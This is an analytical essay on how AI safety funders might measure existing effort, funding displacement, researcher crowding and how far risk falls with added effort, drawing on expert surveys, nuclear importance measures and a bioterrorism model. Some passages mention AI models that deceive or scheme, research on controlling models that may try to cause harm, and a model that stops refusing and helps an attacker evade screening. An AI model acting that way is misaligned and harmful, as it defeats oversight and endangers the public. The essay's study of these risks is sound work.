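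The sums are rough because Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 72% of the 2025 figure, and what it gave that year has at least three defensible values. Its public database shows $324 million from its main AI fund. Manifund counts $409 million by adding $85 million from a second fund, for opportunities in global catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024. The database omits some large grants, including one of $160 million in 2026.

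Forecasts for 2026 are even less reliable. In July, an earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) projected Longview's giving by doubling a half-year rise of $177 million. The November figure of $200 million comes from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its focus areas, including animal welfare.

Commitments also differ from payments. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, but a grant may pay salaries for years. According to a press report that Manifund cites, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $815 million across all its programmes by late September and had paid out nearly $200 million.

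Grant lists leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which may be a large part of the total. They also handle gifts in kind badly. For example, Manifund's table excludes the computing power that the chipmaker Nvidia has promised UK safety and security researchers, which Nvidia values at $250 million over five years. Government money is hard to separate from private money. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million, pools contributions from companies and philanthropists, so adding it to the donors' own totals counts some of the money twice.

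Hardly any of this money is labelled by risk. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* had to assign 89 organisations to one or two causes each, based on a brief look at their websites, just to separate AI from other causes such as biosecurity. A funder who wants to know how much goes to loss of control and how much to misuse would have to sort the AI grants again.

### People and papers

Staff counts include work that no grant pays for. In one count from September 2025, organisations doing technical AI safety had the equivalent of 620 full-time staff, and those doing policy, advocacy and other non-technical work had 489. Its compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. The compiler's estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff.

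People who knew the organisations disputed some entries. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, but the list has 10. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the governance of transformative AI. One organisation appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The biggest omission is probably people who do safety research outside safety organisations, such as academics who call themselves language-model researchers.

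Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the field by research agenda instead. It puts more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's outputs through training until it behaves as intended. Most large AI companies have teams for this, and the work also makes models more useful to customers. The size of the field therefore depends on what one counts as safety work. If these people do not overlap with the 620, including them brings the technical total above 1,100, and adding non-technical staff brings it above 1,600.

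Arb also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five leading AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. For smaller agendas it gives ranges, such as 10 to 50 people for unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Commenting on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the leader of an agenda listed at 1 to 10 people said the true number was about 2.

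Publications are easier to sort. The table below totals the outputs listed under the relevant headings of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* and compares them with the number of staff at organisations in the same category of the September 2025 count. Evaluations are tests of what models can do or tend to do. Control means getting useful work from a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems.

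| Line of work | Full-time equivalents | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 202 |
| Evaluations | 100 | 183 |
| Control | 11 | 22 |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 10 |
| All technical safety | 620 | 772 |

The staff figure for control is certainly too low, because the headcount puts each organisation in a single category. All 50 technical staff of the UK AI Security Institute are counted under evaluations, although Arb lists the institute among the organisations working on control, along with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

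Growth in publications is also a poor guide to growth in effort. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety had about 300 links in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but its *Methodology* (2025) puts the field's growth at around 20% a year and says the reviewers also searched harder. They used only public information, so the review omits work that companies keep private.

Arb deliberately excludes misuse, policy and most work on restraining what AI systems can do from its review. Only six of the outputs it lists concern tests for knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. A funder who took those six as the whole effort against AI-assisted pandemics would think almost nobody worked on the problem, because vaccine research and DNA order screening are classed as biosecurity and aren't counted. The funder might then conclude that pandemics are more neglected than loss of control, which the review covers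 in detail, when most of the difference comes from what the review includes.

### When other funders respond

Cotton-Barratt assumes that other funders do not react to a grant, which he calls "unresponsive funding", but he notes that they could react in either direction. A grant can attract their money by showing that an area is worthwhile, or displace it if they see that the best opportunities have gone and give elsewhere. He expects little reaction in the very short term, possibly some attraction in the medium term, and perhaps displacement in the long term. The timing matters because early money has longer to produce benefits. He lacked data on these reactions, so he kept the assumption as approximately correct.

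A funder who has an estimate of how others will react can adjust for it. Suppose each $1 million given to the biological misuse domain leads others to withdraw $0.4 million (all figures in this example are invented). The domain gains only $0.6 million, but the withdrawn $0.4 million still counts for whatever it achieves elsewhere. With the marginal returns from the earlier four-domain example, the result depends heavily on where that money goes.

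| Where the displaced $0.4 million goes | Fall in risk per $1 million given (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Something with no effect on AI risk | 0.0012 |
| Loss of control | 0.0016 |
| Biological misuse (no displacement) | 0.0020 |
| Policy outreach against racing | 0.0024 |

In the last case the funder does better than if nobody had reacted, because the displaced money moves to a domain with a higher return. The general formula is

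adjusted return = *m* + *a* × (*m* − *w*)

where *m* is the marginal return in the funded domain, *w* is the marginal return in the other use of the responding money, and *a* is the amount that others add for each dollar given. If they withdraw money, *a* is negative.

The formula also prevents a funder from taking too much credit for attracting money. If each $1 million attracted another $0.5 million that would otherwise have gone to loss of control, the adjusted return would be 0.0025. Ignoring what that extra money would otherwise have achieved would give 0.0030. If its other use is equally good, *m* equals *w* and attracting it doesn't change the adjusted return.

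Cotton-Barratt uses a similar discount for money that becomes available once a problem is solved. In his example, other funders of a malaria vaccine would use the freed money 80% as well as the donor could. At that rate, 40% displacement would reduce a grant's value by only 8%. Displacement is a serious problem mainly when the displaced money goes to something much worse.

There is little direct evidence on *a* in AI safety. Coefficient provided most of the counted money in 2025, so predicting how other funders will react mostly means predicting what Coefficient will do. A small donor could ask Coefficient, or ask the applicant who else is considering the proposal.

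Rising totals do not show that a grant attracted new money to a field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round recommended $63.13 million in 2026, nearly twice its 2025 total. Tallinn's share was $34.10 million, about the same as the year before. The increase came from a second funder, Dustin Moskovitz, who provided $29.03 million and is also one of the two main funders behind Coefficient. His contribution increased AI safety funding only if he would not otherwise have given the money to similar work through Coefficient.

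Matching offers raise the same question. Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new joint grantmaking scheme, on condition that others gave $10 million. If both sides would have spent the money on AI safety anyway, the condition changed only which projects received it. When several funders back one organisation, each can claim to have attracted the rest. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names at least four supporters of the research organisation FAR.AI. If each took credit for the whole sum, their claims would total over $120 million.

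Some new donors do arrive, and the *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, its main funder. That is more than twice the previous figure, but it covers all causes. The July version of the bulletin noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders of AI safety had been in the field for a long time. This suggests that existing donors supplied most of the growth, so an organisation should be cautious about assuming that its grants will attract new ones.

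Some funding procedures have displacement built in. Lightcone Commons lets selected people make immediate grants, then reimburses them from the next round's first allocations to the same project. If the project would have received that allocation anyway, the early grant gets it the money sooner but doesn't increase the total. Funders also transfer programmes to one another. In September 2026 Coefficient passed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, and gave it a grant to support the programme. Someone who tracked only Coefficient's own programmes would think that funding for career changes had fallen.

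### Why researchers crowd together

Researchers also respond to one another. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) argue in *On the Direction of Innovation* that when researchers choose their own problems, too many choose the ones with the highest expected returns. A newcomer to a popular problem has some chance of solving it first, but part of that chance comes from lowering the chances of people already working on it. The newcomer ignores this loss because others bear it.

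Their simplest example has two researchers and two problems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that problem H is worth 16 units and problem L is worth 10. One researcher has a 50% chance of solving whichever problem they work on, and two working independently on the same problem have a 75% chance that at least one solves it. The expected total is 8 + 5 = 13 units if they split up and 12 if both work on H, so they should split up.

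They will not do so if each cares only about their own reward. A researcher who joins the other on H can expect half of 12, or 6, which is better than the 5 available from L. But joining adds only 4 to the expected value of work on H, because the first researcher's share drops from 8 to 6. With these probabilities, both will choose H whenever it is worth more than 1.33 times as much as L, but that is best only if H is worth at least twice as much.

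The waste can become much larger over time. When one researcher solves a problem, everyone else working on it has to move to another and start again. Researchers also rush to solve good problems that would still be there next year. Someone planning for the whole group would rush less and leave more people on the less popular problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising work on those problems through grants or prizes. Patents do not help, since they reward people only after they have solved a problem.

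The result depends on its assumptions, including that the number of researchers is fixed and that the reward for solving a problem is proportional to its value to society. Hopenhayn and Squintani acknowledge that the overcrowding may disappear if researchers can switch problems at no cost and do not duplicate one another's work. They also cite later work in which a valuable problem attracts too few people because it is harder.

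### Does interpretability receive too much?

Interpretability is the obvious candidate for crowding in AI safety, and researchers disagree about how much effort it should receive. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal computations. They warn that overinvesting in it could leave AI systems less safe, because further safety training and safeguards based on a model's behaviour may reduce risk sooner. The methods also scale poorly. Training one kind of interpretability tool on a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of hours of processor time, and the leading models are far larger.

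Researchers have used a model's internal activity to detect deceptive behaviour that standard behavioural tests missed. Barez and colleagues expect this kind of analysis to remain indispensable in the near term, though they say researchers have not agreed on whether better training will eventually make it unnecessary. They advise investors to compare the marginal safety improvement from interpretability with that from other uses of the same resources before making large commitments, which is the comparison the equal-marginal rule requires.

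Even the current share is uncertain.

| Measure (2025) | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|
| Outputs, counting all work on models' internals | 26% |
| Outputs, counting only reverse engineering, sparse coding and causal abstraction | 10% |
| Staff at technical safety organisations | 20% |
| The same, with 500 people on iterative alignment added to the total | 11% |

Interpretability's share of the field's effort isn't enough to decide whether to cut it. An advocate of cuts can put that share at a quarter and a defender can put it at a tenth, but even a quarter could be too little if the returns were high enough.

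A better test is whether additional researchers repeat work that others would have done. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which one team explained how small neural networks learn a type of algebra. A second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. A third showed that both were incomplete and found a broader account that covered them. The later teams corrected the first result, which is valuable in a field where a mistaken explanation could make a dangerous model look safe. The crowding model would instead treat them as competing for a prize that only one could win.

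Sparse coding looks more like a crowded line of work. It breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features that people can interpret. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for the sparse autoencoder, the main tool of sparse coding, and said it was giving such research lower priority. Yet sparse coding had 44 outputs in that year's review, more than any other agenda except attacks on current models. Pragmatic interpretability, which applies simpler tools directly to safety problems, had three. Delay may explain part of the difference, since papers appear months after researchers choose a topic. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a history of 18 research directions, finds that money and research attention rarely align and that one tends to follow the other by years.

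Crowding is only one possible explanation. AI safety is growing by about a fifth each year, so some people who enter interpretability might otherwise have done no safety work, in which case they aren't being drawn away from other safety problems. Rewards in the field may also have little to do with the value of solving a problem. Arb concedes that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the kind people can already write papers about. If researchers choose interpretability because it is easy to publish, a funder should pay for useful work that is hard to publish, whether or not the popular topics are crowded.

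The case for cutting interpretability as a whole is therefore weak, but there is a fair case for being selective within it. Before funding another sparse-coding project, a grantmaker should find out how many teams are working on the same question and how much longer the answer would take without the grant.

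## Measuring how far a risk falls when effort is applied

A funder who knows how much effort a domain already receives still needs to know how strongly its risk responds to additional effort. There are three ways to estimate this. An analyst can calculate the elasticity from how a risk changed when effort changed. Experts can forecast a risk with and without a safety measure. Engineers can model the steps that lead to an accident and calculate how much of the risk depends on each step.

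### Elasticity from observed changes

Responsiveness is defined for a small rise in effort. For large changes, the formula is

*ε* = ln(*R*₀/*R*₁) ÷ ln(*E*₁/*E*₀)

where *R*₀ and *E*₀ are the risk and the effort before the change, and *R*₁ and *E*₁ are the same quantities afterwards. Suppose an AI company doubles the number of people who attack its own models before release, and the share of outside attacks that get past the safeguards falls from 8% to 6% (invented figures). The responsiveness is 0.288 ÷ 0.693, or 0.42. Dividing the 25% fall by the 100% rise would give 0.25, which is too low because dividing the percentages works only for small changes.

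Nobody can apply this formula directly to a catastrophe that has never happened. Analysts can only measure substitutes, such as the number of successful attacks on safeguards, and even these are hard to interpret because the AI models and the attackers change at the same time as the effort. Reducing successful attacks lowers the risk of catastrophe only to the extent that a catastrophe would depend on them. For most AI risks, analysts therefore have to rely on judgment or a model of the risk.

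### The Delphi study

The survey by Saeri and colleagues contains two forecasts for each of 24 AI risks. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025. To qualify, experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. About 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies.

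Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other respondents nominated themselves or came through professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that volunteers for such surveys may be more worried about AI than other experts are, and that respondents may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in, which were the only ones they rated.

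For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030, with the same threshold for catastrophe as before (for example, more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses). They did this for two scenarios:

- Under *business as usual*, organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures specific to AI.
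- Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five risks remained above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table shows seven risks for which both probabilities are available.

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Absolute fall (percentage points) | Relative fall |
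|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9.0 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7.0 | 39% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 | 29% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 | 58% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 5.8 | 45% |

Dangerous capabilities are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. Misalignment means AI systems acting against human goals or values. Competitive dynamics are races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. The 17% for misalignment is the mitigated figure plus the 8-point fall that Saeri and colleagues report. The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from PPC Land, a marketing news site that covered the study.

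### Absolute and relative falls

Absolute and relative falls rank the risks differently. Weapons and cyberattacks rank third by absolute fall but fifth by relative fall, while false information moves from sixth to third. The absolute fall shows how much risk the mitigations would remove, but the relative fall corresponds to responsiveness, which is a ratio of percentages.

A funder who confuses responsiveness with the absolute fall in risk will count the size of the risk twice. The identity for marginal return multiplies size by responsiveness, and the absolute fall already includes both. If the funder then gives dangerous capabilities extra weight for being a large risk, that domain will look more attractive than the forecasts justify.

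Many of the differences in relative fall are too small to matter. The mitigated figures are rounded to whole percentages, so the true relative fall could be from 42% to 47% for dangerous capabilities and from 41% to 49% for false information. Only competitive dynamics at the top and environmental harm at the bottom clearly keep their ranks after allowing for rounding. Sampling error adds more uncertainty, and the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks under business as usual runs from 15.1% to 27.5%.

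Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons why larger risks fell further in absolute terms. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, mitigations may already be under way, or larger risks may have more room to fall. The study cannot distinguish between these reasons, but judging by the table, room to fall explains a lot. If mitigations cut every risk by the same 45%, dangerous capabilities would fall by 9.7 points and false information by 5.8, almost exactly as the experts forecast. Weapons and misalignment would also come within half a point of their forecasts. The clear exceptions are competitive dynamics, where the forecast fall is two points larger than a 45% cut would give, and environmental harm, where it is nearly three points smaller.

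The five risks that stay above 10% are not necessarily the hardest to reduce. Dangerous capabilities and environmental harm both end at 12%, but dangerous capabilities falls by nearly twice as much. Saeri and colleagues say these risks persist largely because of structural causes, such as economies of scale in computing and the way commercial and political power reinforce each other. Yet competitive dynamics, which is also structural, falls the most in relative terms. Experts may have made the strong assumption that a pragmatic government would restrain a race between companies.

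The risks look more alike when the outcome measured is average severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, a website that displays the survey results, ranks risks by how much mitigations lower their average severity on the scale from 1 to 5. The reductions range only from 0.36 to 0.53 points. A funder who cares about all levels of harm would therefore see less reason to favour one risk over another than a funder who cares only about catastrophes.

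The threshold also hides some improvements. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, told experts to use the highest severity level when several types of harm were possible. If mitigations prevented every death from AI-assisted weapons but left a $150 billion cyberattack just as likely, that attack would still count as a catastrophe. Reducing the death toll of a pandemic from 50 million to 2 million would not change the probability of catastrophe either.

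### What the forecasts leave out

The mitigations in the second scenario are undefined. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they thought a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor the answers without meaning much even to experts. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies, and the written comments suggest that they did. One expert on discrimination had in mind bias audits, more diverse training data and human oversight, while an expert on toxic content listed safety filters, labels on synthetic media and pressure from advertisers. The falls for different risks therefore reflect different sets of policies, some of which may be much more ambitious than others.

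The survey included no questions about cost, so converting the falls in risk into responsiveness requires assuming how much effort would increase. The next table applies the logarithmic formula under two such assumptions.

| Risk | Responsiveness if effort doubles | Responsiveness if effort rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 1.25 | 0.38 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 0.84 | 0.25 |
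| Power centralisation | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Environmental harm | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The order is the same in both columns only because each column assumes the same increase in effort for every risk. If restraining a race took ten times the current effort and reducing environmental harm took only double, environmental harm would be more responsive, at 0.50 against 0.38. All the values in the columns are well above the 0.03 to 0.10 assumed in the earlier four-domain example. To get a responsiveness of 0.10 from the forecasts for dangerous capabilities, effort would have to rise about 340-fold, so either the experts think AI risks respond strongly to effort or they imagined a very large increase in it.

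The second scenario also assumes that the mitigations happen. A grant cannot buy the whole package, but it may make adoption more likely:

risk removed by a grant = rise in the chance of adoption × fall in risk if adopted

If a campaign raised the chance of adoption by one percentage point (an invented figure), it would lower the risk from dangerous capabilities by about 0.095 points. It might lower other risks too, but the funder could not add these reductions together, because the categories overlap and the researchers warned that the scenarios may interact, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). For example, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", as Burnham reports in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. If slowing a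 race made a biological attack less likely, experts might count the same benefit under both competitive dynamics and weapons.

Averages can also exaggerate agreement about how much mitigations would help. Suppose nine experts put a risk at 2% in both scenarios, and a tenth lowers their estimate from 80% to 30%. The average falls from 9.8% to 4.8%, although nine of the ten see no benefit. In the survey itself, the shift between scenarios was statistically significant for all 24 risks in tests that compared each expert's two answers, so the expectation that mitigations would help was widespread. But the size of the fall could depend heavily on a minority, because experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes.

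Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study of how effective and tractable particular mitigations are, which would be more useful to a funder than repeating the same two scenarios. Until someone runs that study, the forecasts are reasonable evidence that experts expect mitigations to help, but weak evidence about which risk should receive additional funding.

### Forecasts with specified conditions

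For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then said how their estimates would change if large language models gained certain abilities and if various mitigations were in place.

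The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models had several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. By these estimates, safeguards on AI models could lower the annual risk by at most 1.2 percentage points, even if they completely cancelled the models' effect. To lower it further, a measure would also have to prevent epidemics that people could cause without AI.

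Experts' answers are easier to use when the question specifies the conditions. If a forecast assumes that every supplier of synthetic DNA must screen its orders, for example, the experts all have roughly the same policy in mind, and a funder can find out what it costs. But the answers cover only one outcome and a few measures, so they cannot replace a survey of 24 risks. The two studies' figures also cannot be compared directly. An annual risk of 1.5% amounts to about 7% over five years, while the Delphi study's figure for weapons and cyberattacks is 21%. But the Delphi category also includes financial losses from cyberattacks, and its figure is an average rather than a median.

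Conditional forecasts can mislead even when the measure is clear. Governments tend to adopt safety measures when alarmed, so the measures are more common where the danger is greatest. The next table shows how this can hide a measure's effect. All figures are invented, and the two situations are equally likely.

| Situation | Risk without screening | Risk with screening | Chance that governments require screening |
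|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 4% | 2% | 80% |
| Calm | 1% | 0.5% | 20% |

Screening halves the risk in both situations, from 4% to 2% in the alarming one and from 1% to 0.5% in the other. But governments are more likely to require screening when the situation is alarming. If a forecaster learns only that they have required it, the chance that the situation is alarming is 80%, and the risk is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.5%, or 1.7%. If they have not required it, that chance is 20%, and the risk is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.6%. A funder who compared the two forecasts would wrongly conclude that screening slightly raises the risk.

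Researchers can avoid this by asking forecasters to imagine that the measure is introduced and everything else stays the same. They should also state the measure's cost. For example, they could ask for the risk in 2030 with and without an extra $100 million spent on DNA screening. The answers would give the marginal return directly, although they would be hard to check against events.

### Importance measures

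Paired forecasts treat each risk as a single quantity, but engineers often divide a risk into the failures that would have to occur. They estimate the probability of each failure and combine the probabilities in a model. They then use importance measures to calculate how much the total risk depends on each failure.

Suppose there are two ways in which a biological attack could happen. In the first, an attacker gets past an AI model's safeguards, with probability *q*₁ = 0.1, and then past a DNA supplier's screening, with probability *q*₂ = 0.2. In the second, an insider at a laboratory releases a pathogen that is already there, with probability *q*₃ = 0.01. The figures are invented. The total risk is

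*R* = *q*₁*q*₂ + *q*₃ = 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03

The sum counts the small chance of both attacks twice, but correcting for this changes the total only to 0.0298.

- *Birnbaum importance* is the change in total risk when the probability of a failure goes from 0 to 1. In a model like this one, it also shows how many percentage points the total falls for each point taken off the failure probability.
- *Fussell-Vesely importance* is the share of the total risk that would disappear if the failure never happened.
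- *Risk achievement worth* is the factor by which the total risk would rise if the failure were certain.

| | Safeguards fail (*q*₁) | Screening fails (*q*₂) | Insider attack (*q*₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Risk achievement worth | 7 | 3.7 | 33 |

The insider attack has the highest Birnbaum importance because nothing else has to go wrong, so each percentage point removed from its probability lowers the total risk by one point. But its probability is only one percent, so stopping every insider would eliminate one-third of the risk, while perfect safeguards or perfect screening would each eliminate two-thirds. The safeguards and the screening therefore rank first on Fussell-Vesely importance.

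Which measure a funder should use depends on whether money reduces a probability by a fraction of its value or by a fixed number of percentage points. If $1 million cuts any of the three probabilities by a tenth of its value, it lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points when spent on safeguards or screening and by 0.1 points when spent on insiders. If $1 million instead cuts any of them by half a percentage point, it lowers the risk by 0.1 points when spent on safeguards, 0.05 when spent on screening and 0.5 when spent on insiders. The first assumption is usually more realistic, since it is easier to cut a 20% failure rate by half a point than a 1% rate.

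Fussell-Vesely importance also connects this method to elasticity. In the example, a 1% fall in *q*₁ lowers the total risk by 0.67%, so

responsiveness of the total risk = Fussell-Vesely importance × responsiveness of the failure

If the safeguards' failure rate has a responsiveness of 0.42, as in the example of the company that doubled its testing, the responsiveness of the total risk to that work is 0.67 × 0.42, or 0.28. People can therefore use counts of attacks on safeguards to estimate how much the work reduces the risk of a catastrophe, without having to observe one.

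The measures change as the risk changes, so funders should recalculate them after any large improvement. For example, if better safeguards cut *q*₁ to 0.05, the total risk falls to 0.02 and the Fussell-Vesely importance of screening falls from 0.67 to 0.5. Funders also should not divide a budget in proportion to the Fussell-Vesely figures, which add up to 1.67 because the same attack is counted under both safeguards and screening.

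The example also assumes that the two defences fail independently. An attacker clever enough to defeat the safeguards may also be good at avoiding the screening. If screening fails half the time against such attackers, the probability of the first kind of attack rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the total risk doubles to 0.06, and the insider's Fussell-Vesely importance falls from 0.33 to 0.17. AI makes this dependence more likely, because a model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests could also advise its user on avoiding the screening.

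### How nuclear regulators use the measures

Operators of nuclear power stations use models of this kind, called probabilistic risk assessments, to estimate how often an accident would damage a reactor's core. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 50.69 allows operators to classify equipment by its importance to safety and relax some special requirements for the less important items. The industry's guidance, NEI 00-04, normally treats equipment as a candidate for the important group if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005 or its risk achievement worth is above 2. A panel of experts then reviews the classification, because the model may omit something.

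The two tests identify different equipment. A pump that often breaks down may account for a noticeable share of the risk, and so have a high Fussell-Vesely importance, even if other pumps can usually replace it. A part that almost never fails contributes little to the current risk, but it has a high risk achievement worth if its failure would be disastrous. The Commission also uses a rescaled Birnbaum measure in an index of how well backup systems perform. The index converts extra time out of service into an estimated increase in the frequency of core damage.

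An AI safety funder could likewise use Fussell-Vesely importance to decide where to make improvements and risk achievement worth to decide what not to cut. If a company protects its models so well that theft is very unlikely, further protection may remove almost no risk, but dismissing the security team could greatly increase it.

The nuclear industry has long operating records for pumps, valves and generators. AI safety has few comparable records, so analysts must estimate many inputs by judgment. The calculation is still useful because it shows which estimates most affect the result, but the result is no more reliable than the estimates.

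### A quantitative model of AI-assisted bioterrorism

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows how a simple model of attacks by lone individuals can turn AI test results into estimates of risk. The model combines historical cases, expert judgment and the frequency of comparable events. In the main scenario, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also enables them to plan an attack. The report estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which the report values at about $100 billion.

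A summary with nearly the same title, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a rise in probability from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths and $120 billion in damage. Dividing expected deaths by the rise in probability implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic in the report and 2 million in the summary. The summary adds that experts and forecasters who reviewed the work found similar median ranges, and that all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

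These figures allow a rough calculation of importance, as do those from the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Source | Annual risk without the AI abilities | Annual risk with them | Share of the higher risk due to AI | Higher risk ÷ lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% | 80% | 5 |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | 0.15% | 1.0% | 85% | 6.7 |
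| *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, summary | 0.1% | 0.6% | 83% | 6 |

The share due to AI is a Fussell-Vesely importance. If attackers had these abilities, a safeguard that completely removed the abilities would cut the risk by 80 to 85%. The last column is a risk achievement worth. If such a safeguard were already working perfectly, losing it would make the risk five to seven times as high, well above the nuclear guidance's threshold of 2.

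The agreement between the rows is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because two rows describe the same model and all three rely partly on expert judgment. The outcomes also differ, because the Forecasting Research Institute counted any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, while the bioterrorism model covers only lone attackers.

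The main scenario also changes both the ability to make a pathogen and the ability to plan an attack. If an attacker needs both, just as the first route in the engineering example requires two failures, then blocking either one could prevent most of the increase in risk. If each ability is dangerous alone, blocking one would achieve much less. To choose between a safeguard on laboratory advice and one on attack planning, a funder would need to rerun the model with only one of the abilities changed.

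Even so, the model lets a funder estimate what a safeguard is worth. If a safeguard stopped half the increase in risk, it would prevent about 6,000 expected deaths a year, worth roughly $50 billion at the report's valuation. A research programme with a 1% chance (an invented figure) of producing that safeguard would be worth about $500 million for each year the safeguard remained effective. The funder would then have to multiply this by the probability that AI gives people these abilities, and reduce it further if somebody else would have developed the safeguard anyway.

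## Turning expert judgments into rankings and budgets

Few AI risks have a model as detailed as the one for lone bioterrorists, so a funder comparing dozens of lines of work usually has to ask specialists to rate them and then turn the ratings into a ranking or grants. Two recent studies used rating scales. The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead has its evaluators draw curves, which take longer to produce but can be converted directly into grants.

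### A survey of 105 research areas

For the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research. The specialists said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- *Importance*: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
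- *Tractability*: an additional $10 million over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

An area's *promise* is its mean importance multiplied by its mean tractability, with a maximum of 25. Promise resembles a marginal return because it multiplies the benefit of solving a problem by the progress that another $10 million would buy. It needs no separate factor for neglectedness, since that money is added to whatever the area already receives.

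O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, starting with those who had written key papers in each area, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Participants rated only the areas they knew. Each area received 5.2 assessments on average, but the ranking excludes 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on at least one question. The table shows the top ten, with the number of raters in brackets.

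| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
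| Tests for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Measuring the behaviour of interacting agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Security of interacting agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

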